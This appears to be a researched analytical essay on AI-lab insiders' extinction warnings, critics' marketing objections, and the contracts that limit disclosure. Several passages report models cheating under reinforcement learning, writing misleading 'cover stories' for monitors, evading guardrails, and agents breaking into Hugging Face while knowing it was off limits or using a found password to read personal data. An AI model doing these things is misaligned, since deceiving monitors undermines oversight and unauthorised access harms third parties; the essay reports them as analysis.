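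### People who see unreleased models

On the morning after the thread, Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously" because the people giving them see models that the public has not seen. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of lab employees for months and found them increasingly "spooked". The two judgements are compatible if taking a warning seriously means looking into it rather than believing it. Casey Newton (2026) took much the same position in *The AI safety vibe shift*. He accepts that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, blame-shifting and trying to capture their regulators, but still thinks their warnings deserve attention. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

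Outsiders can check some of what insiders have access to, so "impossible" goes too far. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic staff were working with a stronger model than the public had, but on the company's account the lead was modest at that point, so Axios' argument from privileged access was weaker in September than it sounds.

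The case for this view had become much stronger by 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

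The sources gave technical reasons, which Coxon's thread mostly lacked. Under reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to score well, including by getting round their safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

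OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model for more security work. As Mills reports the replies, neither company disputed what the employees were said to fear. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good objection to internal-only use, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

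Anonymity made this story possible. It let employees describe an unreleased product when they might have lost their jobs for discussing it openly, and it let a reporter compare their accounts. They also gained no fame from speaking, which removes one motive that critics attributed to Coxon. But readers cannot find out what each source had seen, how senior they were, what shares they hold, or whether many of them belonged to one worried team. Because the sources are unnamed, readers can also hardly judge their sincerity by what they risked. The story does not give "many employees" as a share of the workforce. Two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of two companies that employ thousands, and some of what they reported was their colleagues' beliefs rather than their own.

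So the November report is more specific about the models than Coxon is, but its speaker is harder to check than Hubinger. Independent evaluators could make up for this, and the companies have already agreed to them in principle. In September Altman welcomed the idea of evaluators with "employee-like access" and promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in having them. They could test whether the strongest internal models hide their reasoning and publish the answer under their own names.

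## The view that the danger is overstated or the warnings serve the companies

Better evidence about unreleased models would not satisfy every critic. Some doubt that misbehaving models will lead to human extinction, and others suspect that AI companies profit from the idea.

### Lambert's case against the extinction forecast

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models (ones anyone can download and run), published *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* in his newsletter Interconnects two days after the thread. He thinks Coxon meant well and that a substantial group of lab staff share Coxon's views. But he considers the probability of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", and would prefer a debate about disasters caused by AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

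Lambert mainly disputes the insiders' argument about recursive self-improvement. As he reconstructs it, progress is fast and depends heavily on AI tools, which already surpass people in some fields, so AI will do more and more of the work on itself until it surpasses people in every relevant way. Lambert thinks this ignores human bottlenecks, since people still have to build the models and decide how an organisation spends its resources. He also expects models to remain weak at intuition and creativity. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement", in which labs can spend more computing power on finding a better recipe for a model but get much smaller returns than the insiders expect. Explosive progress would require efficiency gains that build on one another and make models drastically smaller and cheaper, and he sees no sign of such gains.

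That is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion, but it doesn't make extinction too unlikely to discuss. Suppose each round of self-improvement brings 80% of the gain of the round before. The process is lossy and eventually levels off, but the total gain is five times the first round's. At 50%, the total is twice the first round's. Nobody knows the real percentage, or how much total gain would be dangerous. Lambert objects that "we do not have proof" that self-improvement causes the predicted risks, but someone who puts a risk at 10% is not claiming proof.

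The limits Lambert describes may also change. Two days before his essay, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Lambert already counts mathematics among the models' strengths, but mathematicians rely heavily on intuition and creativity.

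Lambert and his friends outside the big labs also find that insiders, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Many of these insiders bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, but Lambert thinks that does not make their next forecast right. Their record should still give that forecast some weight. Lambert discloses a stake of his own. As a supporter of open models, he feels "particularly exposed" because he expects severe restrictions on them if someone uses one for a deliberate attack.

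Lambert's view of the near-term danger is surprisingly close to Coxon's. He thinks the biggest short-term risk may be that labs have not secured their own infrastructure and do not watch their models closely enough. He notes that, by OpenAI's own account, its models misbehaved over months, and in some cases the company did not know about the hacks for weeks. He expects financial pressure to wear down whatever caution followed. He wants labs to tell outside scientists more and to face punishment when they commit crimes unintentionally.

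One reader replied that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a substantial risk of losing control even without recursive self-improvement. Lambert had found some comfort in that the agents were pursuing the task they had been given. The reader cited a report by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents knew Hugging Face was off limits and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this rarely stopped them. This is a strong reply to Lambert's reassurance, though a break-in is still very far from extinction. The reader also pointed out that if poor security at the labs is the main danger, equally capable open models would be worse, because anyone could run them with no security.

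### Newport and the unsupervised agent

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also thinks the insiders have misidentified the danger. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary computer program that prompts a language model for the next step, given a goal and the current situation. The program carries out the suggestion, records the result and prompts the model again. Millions of software developers use such agents every day, and Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents.

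The agents behind the summer's attacks, in his account, had four further features:

- They had tools and information made for hacking.
- Their language model had no guardrails against dangerous or illegal requests.
- The program placed few or no limits on the actions it would carry out.
- They ran unsupervised, sometimes for days, and kept trying when something failed.

Newport does not believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they will inevitably cause harm. He proposes that Anthropic and OpenAI stop making such agents more powerful, which he says would have "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

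This warning is more useful than Coxon's in one respect, because an inspector could visit a lab and check for each of the four features. But it does not address Hubinger's concern. Newport guesses that Hubinger had agents like these in mind, but City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Newport's case against that possibility is much thinner than his account of the summer's attacks. He says mainly that language models are more uneven and limited than OpenAI's press releases suggest.

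His claim about revenue is also doubtful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's share prospectus, which told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan. Anthropic could probably give up unrestricted hacking agents at little cost, but agents that work independently for long periods seem central to what it hopes to sell.

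### The marketing argument

Newport guesses that ideology drives the companies, a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence will save the world, and he accuses them of acting "outside market interest". Other critics think the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public (its IPO).

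Critics who see the warnings as marketing argue that talk of extinction makes a product look powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and that it invites rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

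The stronger version of the argument is that people issue these warnings to sell AI. Serazio makes the weaker claim that the warnings help to sell it, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour takes a similar view in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

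Many AI researchers with nothing to sell take the danger seriously, which is evidence against the view that the warnings are a sales tactic. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried. Alexander overreaches when he concludes that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, because the survey did not compare the two.

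Alexander also points to the record of an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei had no job in technology, so he did not invent the fear to promote Anthropic. Seymour answers that the fear has long been useful, since it helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 and still lets careful people argue that they must build AI before reckless ones do.

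The conduct of some departing employees also counts against the stronger version. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Neither acted like someone trying to raise the value of the company he was leaving. This argument is weaker for Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic and presumably stood to gain from its success.

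None of this refutes the weaker version of the claim, since a sincere warning can still sell a product. But its supporters need evidence that extinction talk increases sales or investment, and Serazio offers little. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which have nothing to do with extinction. There is also some evidence that fear is bad for business. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported in August that Anthropic's prospectus was expected to describe the public's hostility to AI as a "key risk factor". Still, a message that alarms the public might impress investors.

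The claim about rules is harder to dismiss. Coxon's proposed temporary ban on improving models would hit the leading labs first, which counts against the idea that it serves them. However, a limit on the whole industry could also protect whichever lab is ahead when it begins. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down unless its competitors do too. One reader of Newport's post thought smaller firms would struggle to pay for specialist lawyers, while another replied that the cost of computing already keeps them out. The best evidence for or against the claim would be the detailed rules that each company supports, including who would be exempt.

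Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objects more to the companies' authority than to their motives. He thinks journalists have let the industry set the terms of the debate by assuming that the people who make AI must understand its dangers best. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, but the industry did not create the story alone. Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. The insiders' warnings could also be correct even if the insiders have too much authority.

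Seymour attacks the forecast itself. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that theories of AI takeover mistake a description of its behaviour for a cause. The objection matters most to the idea that a model could develop new goals, such as avoiding shutdown. It is less reassuring about the break-ins, which did damage whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

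### Anthropic's share prospectus as a test

The day after Coxon resigned, the AI investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote in a post, quoted by SiliconANGLE, that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, "this risk better appear on their S-1". The S-1 is the form a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, and it describes the company's business and risks.

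Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October. According to Nolan, it includes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an acknowledgement that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic therefore passed this test of its sincerity, but the test was too easy, because American law allows investors to sue over important omissions from a prospectus. That gives a company good reason to list even a danger its leaders consider remote, especially after a senior employee has publicly put the probability above 10%. Including extinction is therefore only weak evidence that the company is sincere, though omitting it would have been strong evidence that it isn't.

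The length of the warnings proves little either. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the section also covers ordinary business problems, such as paying for computing capacity that customers don't end up needing. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic said less about extinction in a document written for investors than some of its staff had said on X, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

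The more specific admissions are better evidence. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Mills adds that in one of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, change system settings and read an individual's personal information. These statements make the products look powerful but also unreliable, which is unlikely to reassure business customers. They support Coxon's claim that oversight is lagging behind, but they do not show that the result will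 be extinction.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises Anthropic's prospectus for counting harms only when they might cost the company money. The prospectus lists the company's own public statements about AI risk as a danger because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti proposes a second document about the harms to everyone else, including workers who lose their skills by relying on AI, a problem that he says the prospectus never mentions.

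These warnings did not put investors off. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each and sold about 956 million, raising roughly $79 billion before costs. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Supporters of the marketing argument can cite the sale as evidence, but it has other explanations. Investors may have thought extinction very unlikely. Even an investor who feared it would gain little financially by avoiding Anthropic, since extinction would make every other share worthless too.

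### When precise figures mislead

Critics of vague warnings often ask for numbers, but numbers can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model. However, Anthropic ran the test on an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its most important defences. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two flaws, which have since been fixed. With those two removed, the full success rate fell to 4.4%.

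Anthropic disclosed these conditions itself, so the figure was not false, and the gap between the two models on the same test may still reflect real progress. But repeating the 72% without the conditions gives the impression that Mythos could break into most people's browsers. A precise percentage can be more misleading than a vague warning that obviously lacks evidence, because readers may assume that someone has already checked it.

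The same caution applies to figures about a company's conduct. In September, Anthropic said that roughly 6% of its research computing went to safety, a figure that The Straits Times repeated. Anthropic based the figure on one sample week in July. To judge it, an outsider would need to know whether that week was typical and which projects Anthropic counted as safety.

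## What insiders are able to disclose

Some Anthropic employees presumably know whether that sample week was typical and what the company counted as safety research, but they might break a contract by posting the answers on X. Insiders are often not free to publish the "receipts" Lorenz demands. Several of the obstacles apply mainly to public statements, however, so an insider is freer to take the same facts to a government.

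### Contracts, secrets and fear

The most common obstacle to disclosure is the confidentiality agreement that employees usually sign when they join. It covers non-public information such as training methods, test results and internal messages, and it normally still applies after they leave. It does not stop them from giving an opinion or discussing what the company has already published.

Companies can also sue under trade-secret law over the release of commercially valuable secrets, whether or not a contract forbids it. American law exempts people who confidentially tell an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. The exemption does not cover a post on X, and it may not help someone who fears a danger that breaks no law.

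A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. It generally cannot stop someone from reporting a suspected offence to a regulator, but people may not know that, or may not want to risk a lawsuit to prove it. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican sponsor of a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, has complained of a "chilling effect" on disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

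Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, the most convincing proof is the model's answer, and posting it would spread the instructions. Software flaws raise the same problem. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which other attackers could have used until someone fixed it. An official who can store such material securely could examine it. But this concern applies to little of what Forlini asked for, since an email in which an executive overrules a safety team may embarrass the company but isn't hazardous to publish.

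Fear for one's career is harder to measure. In October 2025 Encode, a small policy non-profit, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He was commenting on a public accusation and revealed no secrets.

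This fear can also deter confidential reports, because an employer may work out who made them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders, warns that complaining inside the company carries risks too. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report a problem probably tell their employer first, so the figure does not show that internal complaints are riskier than external ones.

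In the United States, the limits work roughly as follows:

| Limit | Effect on a public post | Effect on a report to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Forbids non-public information | Usually cannot block a report of illegal conduct; less clear for a danger that is legal |
| Trade-secret law | Forbids valuable secrets | Exempts confidential reports of suspected violations |
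| Non-disparagement agreement | Forbids criticism, even from public facts | Usually cannot block a report of illegal conduct, but may frighten people out of making one |
| Hazardous detail | Strong reason to withhold it | Weak reason, if officials can keep it secure |
| Fear for one's career | Strong | Weaker if the report stays confidential, but still real |

Insiders who are free to make a report may still face retaliation for it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

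### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI's exit agreement restricted former staff far more than an ordinary confidentiality contract does. The public learned about it because of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, mainly forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had resigned. He feared that OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models.

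On 11 May he confirmed in a comment there that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets later estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. His equity had already vested, whereas Coxon gave up shares he had yet to receive. Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He also pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. Refusing the exit agreement therefore left him free to criticise OpenAI, but not to publish its documents.

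On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreement. According to a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced the same day, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" or even to admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Departing staff had apparently faced this choice since 2017. Outsiders had heard so little about the agreement because people who signed it could not reveal that they had.

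OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication, according to Piper. The next day, Sam Altman apologised on X and promised that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

Vox published leaked company documents on 22 May that cast doubt on this. Business Insider reports that Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo adds that papers he and other senior executives signed gave the company power over former employees' equity. His signature shows that he formally approved this power, but it does not prove that he knew about the threat, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely.

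On 23 May the company reversed its policy, telling former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most of them from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit contract, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

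It is hard to tell how many people felt free to speak after that. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Some of the others may have had no reason to announce it. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compares the problem to the "warrant canaries" used by some internet companies, which state on their websites that they have never received a secret order for their customers' data and delete the statement if they receive one. Readers can then infer that an order has arrived without the company breaking the law. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticise a lab can say so, which makes the silence of the others stronger evidence that they are not.

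### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one was a current Google DeepMind employee, and one had formerly worked there. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, at DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

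The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They said ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks the company is about to train a model it cannot control may have no broken law to point to, even if the danger is much greater than when a company falsifies a legally required test.

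They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

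Only the fourth request would have done much to help someone publish the kind of records Lorenz demanded, and it drew the sharpest criticism from inside OpenAI. Achiam, who later became head of mission alignment, argued on X that it would in effect let safety staff disclose company secrets whenever they personally thought it right. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive discussions if they expected those staff to publicise what they heard.

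Achiam's argument has force even though the request applies only after other routes have failed, because the employee would often decide whether they had failed. If he was right about how colleagues would react, giving safety staff a right to publish would leave them with less information to disclose. The objection is much weaker against the other three requests, because letting an employee take a concern to an independent expert or a regulator does not make the company's secrets public.

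OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff.

Journalists noticed that the signatories gave few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in that day's New York Times coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain why the charges felt "so thin", but criticised people who sign such letters for not connecting their fears to particular products and decisions.

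The same article praised a 165-page paper that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published that day. Aschenbrenner described a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and explained the dangers he saw along it. OpenAI had reportedly fired him in April for leaking, so he had legal worries of his own. His forecasts were as untestable as most, but readers could examine his reasoning. Confidentiality agreements seldom prevent researchers from explaining their reasoning.

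### The complaint to the securities regulator

Whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024. They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law by discouraging staff from warning regulators. According to the complaint, OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards the government pays some whistleblowers.

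The charge of restricting what staff could tell a regulator was more serious than one of banning public criticism, because a company can defend keeping its secrets off the internet but has much less excuse for keeping them from a regulator. The complaint was also specific, because an investigator could compare the wording of the contracts with the rules.

Five senators wrote to Altman that month and asked him to confirm that the company would remove any terms penalising employees for raising concerns. In August, Grassley asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC in response to the complaint. This does not settle the legal question, because regulators do not announce every inquiry and may drop a valid complaint for other reasons.

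### Speak-up policies since 2024

Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. After LessWrong users raised the matter, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and that everyone who had signed one could now say so. He also said Anthropic had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June 2024 and would not enforce the existing ones. The financial threat was therefore much weaker than at OpenAI. But some of Anthropic's agreements had also been secret, so outsiders could not tell which former employees were withholding criticism.

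Companies have since published more about how staff can raise concerns. OpenAI released a three-page policy in October 2024 and expanded it to thirteen pages in January 2026. The new version has a separate category for AI safety concerns, with examples such as breaches of the company's safety framework, and covers employees' rights to report to outside authorities. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within two business days. AIWI judged that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It could not tell how independent the people handling complaints were from executives, or whether the promise not to retaliate was legally binding.

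In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* recorded that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy but planned to release more. By late January, Anthropic had published a policy covering reports that it was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. At that time, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

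The companies rank differently on whether their contracts can silence people. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection. That doesn't prove it gags its staff, but an employee deciding whether to speak would still have reason to worry.

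These policies are all voluntary, and a company can withdraw them. The Information reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that trade secrets could leak. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which the article does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### The executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

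OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive the same month it published its longer policy. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the preceding weeks she had objected to a risky product launch, a planned "adult mode", and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the discrimination allegation.

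The timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which account is true. An employee who raises concerns may also have committed misconduct, or the company may be using the charge as a pretext. To judge which happened here, an outsider would need to know when the discrimination complaint arose, who investigated it and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. Sayidali and colleagues want stronger legal protection for AI whistleblowers, and Koch leads AIWI, so they are advocates on this issue, but they report both the company's explanation and her denial.

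They argue that the dismissal discourages everyone still at OpenAI from objecting, because almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. It could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, since colleagues who cannot see the evidence may still conclude that objecting is dangerous. The dismissal also gives employees a reason to be vague, because someone who opposes a named product launch is easier to identify than one of the hundreds who may worry about the direction of the industry.

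Other cases suggest that speaking out does not have to end a career. Ziegler and Saunders, who had left OpenAI before they signed the "Right to Warn" letter, now work at Anthropic. Nanda still leads a team at DeepMind. But all three have scarce skills, and neither Ziegler nor Saunders returned to the company he had criticised. The six anonymous signatories evidently thought that signing openly could harm their careers.

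### How much vagueness the limits explain

Coxon did not say in his thread or his interview with Axios that a contract kept him from disclosing more. He very probably owes confidentiality to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Kokotajlo did to OpenAI. A non-disparagement agreement is a much less likely explanation for what he left out. Both companies had dropped such clauses from their standard exit terms about two years before he resigned, and he accused both by name while still holding OpenAI equity.

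Confidentiality is a good explanation for why he did not provide emails or test results, or say which executives were privately afraid. It may also explain some of his caution about matters that were not strictly secret. It is not always obvious when a general impression reveals confidential information, and a sensible lawyer would tell a departing employee to avoid borderline statements. In November, Axios got its more detailed account of unreleased models from people who would not give their names.

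However, he could have filled the gaps in his reasoning from public facts, so confidentiality does not explain them. He could probably also have said that he knew more than he was free to publish, or that he was willing to talk to officials. From either statement, readers would have known whether there was more to ask him for.

Insiders may also stay silent because they have no scandal to reveal. After Anthropic released Nanda from his non-disparagement agreement, he wrote that he didn't "really have anything too disparaging to say". He is only one former employee, but Coxon also said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic. The limits on disclosure are therefore a much better excuse for the lack of records in Coxon's warning than for its lack of argument, and they give readers no reason to assume that he was hiding something worse.

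## Whether specific warnings have achieved more

Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini suggested that a more specific warning might already have brought some change. Other insiders had accused technology companies before him, some in far more detail, and their cases give her suggestion some support, but less than one might expect.

### The evidence OpenAI's board kept private

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), a leaked internal memo then attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications" and ruled out malfeasance or anything to do with safety, security or finance. Many observers assumed there had to be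 a bigger reason.

Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive on 19 November, threatened to resign unless the directors gave evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Staff and investors demanded Altman's return, and he got his job back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors did have evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, later testified that he had spent about a year gathering it (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from his October 2025 questioning in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, describes a 52-page memo with screenshots. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever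 sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

Publishing the memo would have given staff something definite to argue about, but it might not have saved the board's decision, because a hostile reader would soon have found its weaknesses. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati later championed Altman's return. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever said he had not spoken to that colleague and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also repeated a claim that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had essentially lost an earlier job, and said it had not occurred to him to ask Brockman about it.

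The law firm WilmerHale investigated the episode for a new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons, which were a loss of trust and not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not weigh the evidence. OpenAI did strengthen its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

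Two of the ousted directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). Toner did not give examples publicly until May 2024, six months after the firing. Fortune (2024) reports her saying that Altman had withheld information from the board, which "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shear had wanted this kind of detail, but the new board had already endorsed Altman by then.

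Even sworn testimony did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman in 2023. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the court in Musk's case that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, but a pattern of behaviour. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury threw out Musk's claims because he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins or whether the board's judgement of Altman was correct.

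This was a dispute about honesty and oversight rather than a warning about dangerous AI, so it is an imperfect precedent for Coxon. It does show that people can truthfully state their reasons for an accusation and still persuade hardly anyone. But the details given later fit poorly with the critics' prediction, because they did not dislodge Altman either. The directors might have achieved more by giving examples while they still had the power to act on them.

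### Claims that needed inside records

Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" in May 2024 was general, but he also complained more specifically that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning access to the specialised chips that AI research needs. Outsiders could compare this complaint with a promise OpenAI had made in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to study the control of superintelligence. It had promised that work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years.

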